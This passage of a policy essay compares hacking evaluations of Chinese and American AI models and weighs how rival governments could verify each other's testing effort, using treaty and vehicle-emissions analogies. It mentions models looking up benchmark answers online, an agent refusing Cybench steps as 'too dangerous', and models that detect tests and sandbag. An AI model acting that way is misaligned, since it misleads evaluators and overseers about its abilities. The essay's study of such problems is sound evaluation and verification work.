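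Giving every model the same tools can also favor some models over others. When CAISI gave agents internet access on Cybench, it found that GPT-5 looked up an answer online in three cases and o3 in one. It found no such cases for the other models, including two from DeepSeek and one from Alibaba. Internet access would therefore have slightly raised the American models' scores without reflecting any greater hacking skill.

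Refusals probably explain little of the gap. For the ability tests, CAISI used American models with their external filters switched off, but left every model's refusal training in place. GLM-5.2 never refused on the ten ExploitBench tasks that CAISI checked for refusals. UK AISI overcame V4 Pro's occasional refusals by trying again.

### How far better testing could move the lag

CAISI's statistical method allows a rough estimate. It treats models as students sitting an exam. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability

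p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI fits these values to its results and puts the abilities on a scale where each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by about ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and GPT-5.5, then the strongest American model in the comparison, scored 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

V4 Pro roughly matched GPT-5, which came out about eight months before GPT-5.5. The American frontier had therefore risen by around 460 points in eight months, or 57 a month. If a better scaffold raised V4 Pro's success rate on such tasks from 50% to 60%, its odds of success would rise by a factor of 1.5. That would add about 70 points, equal to a little over a month of progress. To shrink the lag from eight months to DeepSeek's figure of two, the success rate would have to rise from 50% to about 88%.

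Better scaffolds have produced gains that large, though mostly where the old scaffold lacked something the model needed. The American models might also gain from a better scaffold, which would leave the lag unchanged. Ordinary under-elicitation could plausibly account for a month or two of the difference, but probably not six months.

The British results support the same conclusion. UK AISI says its set-up probably underestimates the open-weight models slightly, because it did no elicitation specific to them. But when it repeated the short-task test with a larger set of 96 tasks and 20 times the token budget (50 million tokens), each Chinese model still matched the same American ones. The larger budget changed the models' scores much more than their relative performance.

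CAISI and the UK institute also both found GLM-5.2 comparable to Opus 4.6 at hacking, despite using different tasks and budgets. This suggests that rivals might find it easier to agree that a model performs like a known reference model than to agree on its score. If a weak scaffold holds back both models, part of its effect cancels out in the comparison. But the comparison is skewed if the scaffold suits only one of them, and two institutes that share software could easily make the same mistake.

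Comparing models at equal token counts also ignores a large difference in price. At advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. For the price of one Opus 4.6 run, an attacker could run V4 Pro 71 times. If a model succeeds in 2% of runs and the runs are independent, it has about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once in 71 runs. A comparison at equal cost could therefore make V4 Pro look considerably more useful to an attacker with little money than the British tests do.

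The most important thing the tests omit is fine-tuning. A state with the weights would probably retrain the model on hacking tasks. The published lags reflect what Chinese models can do as released, with modest help from the tester, so they don't set an upper limit on what Chinese intelligence services could get out of the same weights.

### Objections to the American results

Most direct criticism of CAISI's method comes from online forums. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) relays two complaints about the V4 Pro evaluation. In one, commenters argued that a more aggressive scaffold would have brought out more of the model's strength. CAISI's admission about SWE-Bench Verified gives this some support, though Doolpa reports no measurements from the commenters.

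Others objected that unpublished tests are unfair to open-weight models, whose developers can't prepare for them. This objection is weaker, because American developers can't prepare for them either. If anything, questions are more likely to leak from tests of American models, because CAISI reaches those models through cloud services and the questions leave its own computers. CAISI runs DeepSeek's models on downloaded copies, so DeepSeek sees nothing of those tests. CAISI answers the charge that it chose convenient tests by saying that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and did not select them by their results.

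Some Chinese commentary questions the motive rather than the method. 虎嗅网's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, translates a report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. The report recommends that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of every major Chinese release. The Chinese editors warn readers that the report does not represent objective facts, and describe its security claims as a way of lobbying for action against China. The 72-hour deadline would leave little time for elicitation. A team could run its standard scaffold in three days, but it would struggle to study the failures, improve the prompts and repeat the test.

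American doubts, by contrast, are about what tests of Chinese models might miss. A November report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) finds that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the research organisation GovAI, writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that evaluations have consistently put Chinese models months behind, yet Americans keep asking whether China has a secret advantage that benchmarks don't capture. A low score is unlikely to reassure a government that thinks this way, even if its own institute ran the test.

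### What the Chinese side publishes

Chinese developers publish scores mainly to show how good their models are. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's "under similar token consumption", so it too treated matched budgets as a fair way to compare models. On CAISI's own software benchmark, the model was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. As with DeepSeek, the developer's figures were more favorable than the foreign institute's.

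A company selling a model has much more reason to elicit its coding ability well than to find out how well it hacks. CAISI notes that Z.ai reported no results for hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. So a Chinese declaration about hacking could not reuse Z.ai's published figures, and someone would have to do the elicitation from scratch.

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation, test models for dangerous capabilities, and both have included American models. But a Chinese evaluator can't download the strongest American models. Unless the developer cooperates, it must use the public version, whose filters may block a hacking task before the model tries it. CAISI and the UK institute tested versions with the filters off. Even if both sides used the same scaffold, tools and token budget, the Chinese evaluator would probably record a lower score for the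 same American model.

### What allies share and rivals lack

Allied institutes do much more together than agree on test settings. The third joint exercise used CAISI's implementation of Cybench, although the United States did not take part, and CAISI runs its agents in British software. The institutes divided the analysis, checked one another's grading and discussed unclear tasks until they agreed. When they found a broken task, they could report it without anyone suspecting sabotage.

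A rival could also use the published software, but it would lack the working relationship that allied testers have. If American and Chinese testers disagreed about whether a file error had invalidated a test run, each side would know which answer favored its own government. A written agreement would have to settle many questions that allied staff resolve in conversation.

Open weights make up for some of this. The United States didn't need Beijing's permission to test V4 Pro or GLM-5.2, and a Chinese institute could repeat the work on an identical copy and publish its objections. Each government can produce its own score instead of trusting the other's, and can put more effort into the test if it suspects the other side did too little.

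The British and American institutes had less of this advantage when they tested Kimi K3 without its weights. Because of how the model was hosted, they ran only a selection of their tests. Their estimate of its overall hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than their estimates for other models. They still had some access because Moonshot had already released the model to users. A government has no access to models that its rival keeps for internal use, and it would most need declared scores for those models.

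## Checking a rival's effort: verification proposals and past treaty tests

Suppose government A declares that a model it keeps for internal use scored 17.5% on an agreed set of hacking tasks. Government B can't download the model and test it. Before relying on the score, B would want to know whether A tested the right model, whether the test ran as A described, and whether A's testers tried as hard as they had promised.

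Researchers have made much less progress on the last question than on the other two. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) consider how countries could check evaluations of each other's models. For basic tests, they think developers could in theory show that the tested model is the one in use without exposing either side's secrets, although existing chips may not withstand an attack by a state. They are less hopeful about verifying effort. One building block they list is a "proof of sufficient capability elicitation", which would show that a test is reliable even if the developer or the model is sandbagging, but they warn that such a proof may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems.

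Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, distinguish checking that a developer ran the computations it declared from checking that the resulting model has the properties a rule requires. They leave the content of the tests to the rule, and treat writing a good rule as a separate problem. Their methods could help B find out whether A's 17.5% is genuine, but the two governments would still have to decide how much testing effort makes the score meaningful. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of verification methods, doesn't cover how the United States and China would each check that the other enforces the rules at home, which matters if private companies do the testing.

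### Reading the run logs

A could give B its logs, the records that testing software keeps of each attempt. These can contain the instructions, the model's replies and reasoning, its commands and their results, token counts and error codes. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes staff from the British and American institutes and METR, explains how to use logs.

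One of their examples shows how logs can reveal a poor test. They ran the hacking benchmark Cybench ten times with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the transcripts, they found the agent had declined important steps as "too dangerous" or stopped halfway. A search for words such as "sorry" caught only a few of these cases, because models refuse in many ways.

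B's analysts could look for other signs of weak effort. Repeated "command not found" errors suggest missing tools, and many runs that end at the token limit suggest that the limit was too low. If a model solves hard tasks but fails easy ones, the set-up may be faulty or the model may be holding back. The logs may also show that the model could have recognised the test. In one benchmark, error messages displayed a folder named "benchmark". Other AI models can do much of this reading, but Dubois and colleagues recommend human oversight because these models detect explicit signs better than subtle ones.

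B can read A's logs without access to the model, but the logs can reveal much about A's methods. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that full transcripts might expose scaffolding methods, weaknesses in safeguards or dangerous biological information. A could redact the transcripts, but B most needs to see the prompts and scaffold to judge A's effort.

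A could also alter the logs. To make alterations detectable, A could send B a hash of each log on the day of the run. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing the file almost certainly changes the code. B could later ask for a random sample of logs and recalculate their hashes. If A had altered 50 of 1,000 logs after sending the hashes, a sample of 60 would include at least one altered log more than 95% of the time.

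However, a hash can't show that a log was true or complete when A first wrote it.

### Proving how much computation A used

B could catch an invented log by re-running part of the test and comparing the results. But AI chips round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions affects the answer. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 comes to 100 if the chip rounds after each addition from left to right, but 101 if it adds the two small numbers first. A dishonest tester could blame any mismatch on rounding.

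*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a way to remove this excuse. A checker can usually reproduce the rounding exactly if it knows the type of chip, the software, the model's settings and how many requests the chip was processing together. Only the number of requests changes much while the model runs, and recording it takes one whole number per step. The method failed for some compressed models because their software added numbers in an unpredictable order.

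Re-running the test this way requires A's model weights, so A would probably allow it only in a facility that both sides trusted. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes a check that takes less computation, in which the developer commits to a record of the whole computation and then reveals a few entries. This can detect a model that behaves very differently from the declared one, but the paper acknowledges that this guarantee is relatively limited.

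Another option is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip that can run approved software and sign a statement of what it ran. The UK institute, Anthropic and OpenMined have piloted confidential evaluations with this kind of technology. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), neither Anthropic nor OpenAI documents such protection for the ordinary running of its models, though companies could adapt existing technology within two or three years if a regulator required it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the technology needs more research before governments can rely on it in AI chips.

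One rival may also not trust the company that made the chip. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. They suggest separate devices that both sides could inspect, such as power meters and recorders for the traffic between chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops a method of recording that traffic. The recordings provide raw evidence of computing activity but don't determine whether the activity complies with a rule.

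Even perfect evidence of how much computation A used wouldn't show that A had used it well. A could prove that it used 50 million tokens on each attempt while its scaffold made the model reread the same notes. B would also need the logs to notice the waste.

It is also much easier for A to prove that it ran a declared test than that it didn't secretly run a better one. Baker and colleagues designed their methods to oversee thousands of chips working for months. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, 2,000 chips cost about $5.8 million over two months. Testing twenty configurations on 78 hacking tasks would cost $156,000, by the earlier estimate. A hidden test of that size could easily fall within a power meter's margin of error.

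Staff might reveal what sensors miss. Baker and colleagues recommend interviews with employees and protected channels for whistleblowers. Governments could introduce both without new technology. But the fewer people who know about a violation, the less likely anyone is to report it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, whereas a secret elicitation team might have a dozen carefully chosen members.

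### Calibration on a shared reference model

The two governments could compare their whole elicitation procedures on an open-weight model, as in the earlier comparison of fine-tuning. Suppose A's testers reach 48% and B's reach 36%. With 100 tasks and one attempt at each, the difference has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could plausibly be due to chance. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to about 3.5 points, and B would have to improve its procedure or explain the gap.

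Neither government could simply add the missing 12 points to B's other scores, because elicitation methods transfer poorly between models. The reference model should be close to the frontier, because weaker models gain less from larger budgets and an old one would hide differences between the teams. The strongest open-weight models are now mostly Chinese, so American officials might suspect that Chinese testers know those models' quirks. Using one model from each country would partly answer this objection.

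An ordinary reference model has no known maximum score, so both teams could miss the same ability. A neutral group could instead supply a model in which it had hidden a known ability, like the password-locked models described earlier, and measure how much of that ability each team recovered. This would test the teams more fairly, although artificially hidden abilities may be unusually easy to recover.

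To keep a government from making less effort on its own model than on the reference model, each side could record the hash of its scaffold, prompts and tuning instructions before anyone chooses the reference model. Each side would then have to use that package both on the reference model and for its own declared score, and its rival could check this from a sample of the logs. But a fixed package rules out the adjustments that bring out the best in a particular model. The governments could allow, say, 100 logged hours of adjustment for each model, but they would have no easy way to tell whether a government's engineers had used those hours as productively on their own model as on the reference model.

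### Challenge re-testing

B can test A's effort more directly by sending its own team to try to beat the declared score. METR proposed a similar check for evaluators in general, in which a second team tries to improve on a result. Between rivals, B's team would work under A's supervision, and software would grade the answers so that neither side had to trust the other to do it.

The rules would need a margin for chance, because B's team will score higher about half the time even if the teams are equally good. Suppose each team attempts 400 tasks and A declares 17.5%. If B has to win by more than 6 points, equally good teams will produce a false alarm about 1% of the time, provided their results vary independently. But a 4-point shortfall would usually go undetected, so a low notification threshold would need more tasks or repeated attempts.

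B wouldn't have to challenge every declaration. Suppose it challenges a quarter of them at random, and its team exposes 60% of the careless tests it challenges. Each careless declaration then has a 15% chance of exposure. Over ten such declarations, the chance of at least one exposure is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%.

How much the team can find depends on its access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels, which the table applies to a challenge.

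| Access | What B's team can do | What it could miss | What A risks revealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers, perhaps with filters off or a helpful-only model | Abilities that its prompts don't bring out | The model's abilities and visible behaviour |
| Grey-box | Fine-tune on its own data and see some internal signals or the probabilities of the model's next words | Abilities that respond only to deeper changes | Details of the model's size and design |
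| White-box | Examine and change all internal signals, and control how fine-tuning works | Least, though still no guarantee | Parts of the weights, or even all of them |

A fair challenge would probably need at least grey-box access, because otherwise B's team couldn't fine-tune the model. Charnock and colleagues think this level of access is also what the European code means by the "state of the art". They say companies can reduce the risk of theft by keeping the weights on their own servers and giving evaluators a controlled interface, or by having evaluators work on site.

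Time matters as much as access. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Charnock and colleagues estimate that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new methods, build a suitable scaffold or repeat failed tests. A government could therefore give a rival's evaluators generous access for five days and be fairly confident that they wouldn't beat its declared score. Slow computers or missing software would have the same effect.

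A could also substitute a weaker model. Scher and Thiergart suggest hashing the weights and code during the evaluation and comparing the hashes with those of the model in use, preferably inside protected hardware. This works if A can't secretly run another copy elsewhere. It doesn't help if A has trained the model to perform badly with unfamiliar scaffolds, which is one reason B's team would want to fine-tune the model.

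If B's team beats the score by a wide margin, B has strong evidence that A's test was inadequate, though not that A was dishonest. If the team doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because B's engineers may have been unfamiliar with the model, or B may have told them not to use their best methods so that A couldn't learn them.

### The leakage objection

The main objection to all these checks is that if A shows B an excellent hacking scaffold to prove that its test was serious, B can use the scaffold with its own models the same day.

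Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, 2025) warn that sharing evaluation methods could help a rival improve its own models. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which greatly improved language models' results on many tasks and later became part of the standing instructions for some reasoning models. They add that a good test of a dangerous ability lets a rival measure its progress towards that ability. They therefore consider evaluations a harder area for cooperation than verification research or shared protocols, though they don't conclude that rivals should avoid it.

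The objection is strongest for the side with better methods. It is weaker for techniques that companies already sell to the public, such as Claude Code, or that suit only one developer's models. But Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a single improvement can matter, and officials may not know which techniques will help a rival.

One reply is to share only a minimum list of widely known techniques that every test must include. Bucknall and colleagues argue that agreeing on established practices carries little risk, because neither side has to reveal anything new. They also think shared testing software, such as the UK institute's Inspect, poses less of a problem than the elicitation techniques people use with it. A minimum list would rule out the worst tests, such as one without a command line. But a government could still keep its best methods out of the declared score, so the rival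 would learn only a lower bound on what the model can do.

The governments could also exchange older methods. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. According to Bucknall and colleagues, this was possible partly because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information. A could record the hash of its AI scaffold when it declares a score and hand over the scaffold a year later. B could then check whether A had made a serious effort by the standards of the time. The delayed check would deter cheating if A expected to make more declarations, but B would learn of a violation only after the model had been in use for a year.

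In a sealed facility, the two states could use current methods without disclosing them. B would bring its scaffold, A would bring its model, and only the score would leave. Baker and colleagues describe small computing clusters for this kind of work, in which one side guarantees that the equipment is sound while the other controls everything that goes out. A total score on 400 tasks has 401 possible values, so it contains less than nine bits of information. A list of which tasks the model solved contains up to 400 bits, and full transcripts contain far more.

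Elicitation depends on seeing why a model fails. Engineers who receive only a number can't tell whether the agent lacked a skill or mistyped a file name. If they read the transcripts inside the facility, they will remember some of what they saw when they leave. For verification more generally, Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting such leaks with inspectors who live on site with restricted communication, or with an AI "evaluations bot" that both countries build and trust. The bot could experiment and fine-tune but report only the result. Both governments would first have to agree that it was competent and that neither had tampered with it.

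Rivals have accepted similar restrictions before under the Open Skies Treaty, which the United States and Russia have both since left. It allowed observation flights with certified cameras of limited resolution, and the observed country could inspect the aircraft first. A facility could likewise restrict what visiting testers may record. But restricting an elicitation test may cause testers to miss the ability they are looking for, while a low-resolution photograph can still show whether tanks are present.

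### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

The United States and the Soviet Union once had a measurement dispute that resembles the problem of testing effort. Their 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty limited underground nuclear weapon tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified it for 16 years, largely because they disagreed about how to verify the size, or yield, of an explosion.

Distant seismic stations could record an explosion's magnitude, but converting it into a yield required knowledge of the ground. A simplified formula is

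m = c + 0.8 × log₁₀(Y),

where m is the magnitude, Y is the yield in kilotons and c depends on the test site. The ground beneath Nevada weakens seismic waves more than the ground beneath the Soviet site in eastern Kazakhstan, so c is lower for Nevada. Suppose the difference is 0.4. An analyst who applies the Nevada formula to a 150-kiloton Soviet explosion will overestimate its yield by a factor of 10^(0.4/0.8), or about 3.2, and report roughly 470 kilotons. During the 1980s the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, while many seismologists thought the American estimates had not allowed enough for this difference.

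The Reagan administration preferred a method of measuring yield that required access to the test site. Technicians lowered a cable into the ground near the explosive, and the shock wave crushed it from the bottom up. The speed at which the cable shortened indicated the yield. Soviet officials favoured seismic measurement, which was less intrusive.

In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union tried the methods together. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan on 14 September. The host country also measured each explosion. Both countries recorded the explosions at seismic stations and exchanged data on earlier tests, which helped them calibrate the seismic formulas.

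The resulting protocol of June 1990 allowed both methods. For tests with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the shock wave on site and use seismic stations in the testing country. The cables used to measure the shock wave might also have picked up signals about the weapon's design, so the protocol provided for devices to block those signals. The treaty entered into force that December. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as an example of technical cooperation between rivals that helped advance arms control.

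A joint trial on reference models could follow the same pattern. Each government would choose one open-weight model, and both teams would test both models. The four results would show whether one team gets higher scores on both models or each team does better on its own country's model. The governments could do this before agreeing on any threshold, and it would fit within the exchange of testing practices that Bessent proposed.

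The comparison with nuclear testing fails in other respects. An explosion has one yield, whereas better elicitation can keep raising a model's score. A calibration for Kazakhstan remains useful because the rock there doesn't change from year to year, but a new model or scaffold can make an AI calibration obsolete within months. Unlike a nuclear device, a model may also detect that it is being tested and underperform.

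*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, such as the neutron readings that distinguished one type of missile from another under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. AI has no equivalent method for detecting harmful outcomes before they happen. Finally, measuring a shock wave didn't teach either side to build a more powerful bomb, whereas demonstrating elicitation could make the other side's models more useful.

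### Vehicle tests that drifted away from the road

Governments have agreed on detailed test conditions for cars. For decades, European regulators measured fuel consumption and emissions with a laboratory procedure that was part of United Nations vehicle regulations. A car ran on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds called the New European Driving Cycle. Every maker followed the same pattern, so the results looked comparable.

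The procedure left many details open. Before the laboratory test, carmakers measured how easily the car rolled on a track and used the result to set the resistance of the rollers. They could choose favourable tyres, a light version of the car and a warm day. They could start the laboratory test with a fully charged battery, which spared the engine some work. They could then declare a carbon dioxide figure up to 4% below the measured one. Most of this was legal, unlike Volkswagen's software for cheating on emissions tests.

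Small advantages add up. If five choices each lower measured fuel use by 4%, the official figure is about 82% (0.96⁵) of what it would otherwise be, and fuel use without those advantages is about 23% above it. Researchers at the International Council on Clean Transportation compared official figures with data from drivers and found that the gap grew from about 9% in 2001 to around 40% by 2015. Makers had more to gain from each favourable choice during that period, because European governments increasingly tied taxes to the official figures and the European Union introduced fines for makers whose new cars emitted too much on average.

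United Nations negotiators adopted a new test procedure in 2014, and the European Union began to apply it in 2017. It has a longer, faster driving pattern and tighter rules on weight, tyres and batteries. The European Union also added road tests for some pollutants and required new cars to record their actual fuel use. These records show that the gap between official and actual fuel use shrank, but petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 still used about a fifth more fuel than their official figures.

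The new procedure also created an incentive to cheat in the opposite direction. The European Union planned to set future emission limits as percentage cuts from a starting level measured under the new test. In 2018 the European Commission found signs that makers were declaring higher emissions than they had measured, which would have raised the starting level and made later limits easier to meet. It responded by calculating the starting level from measured values. Governments that negotiate AI limits relative to current scores could expect the same behaviour.

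An AI effort standard could fail the way the old driving cycle did. Testers have at least as many choices as car makers, such as a slightly smaller token budget, a simpler memory system, or a prompt that makes it easy for the agent to give up. Each may seem reasonable by itself, but the incentive to combine them would grow once a score triggered burdensome duties. That is a reason to review the rules on a fixed schedule and to limit the total effect of permitted choices, for example by testing a reference model with each side's chosen settings and with a common set, then comparing the results.

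But car regulators have advantages that rival governments would lack. They can buy a car anonymously, withdraw a model's approval or fine its maker. They can also compare the laboratory figure with fuel use in millions of cars on the road. A model that A keeps for internal use produces no such public record. Scher and Thiergart suggest that intelligence agencies could look for signs that a country is using far more capable models than it has declared, for instance in its economy or armed forces. They caution that two important uses, cyber operations and AI development, may be difficult to detect.
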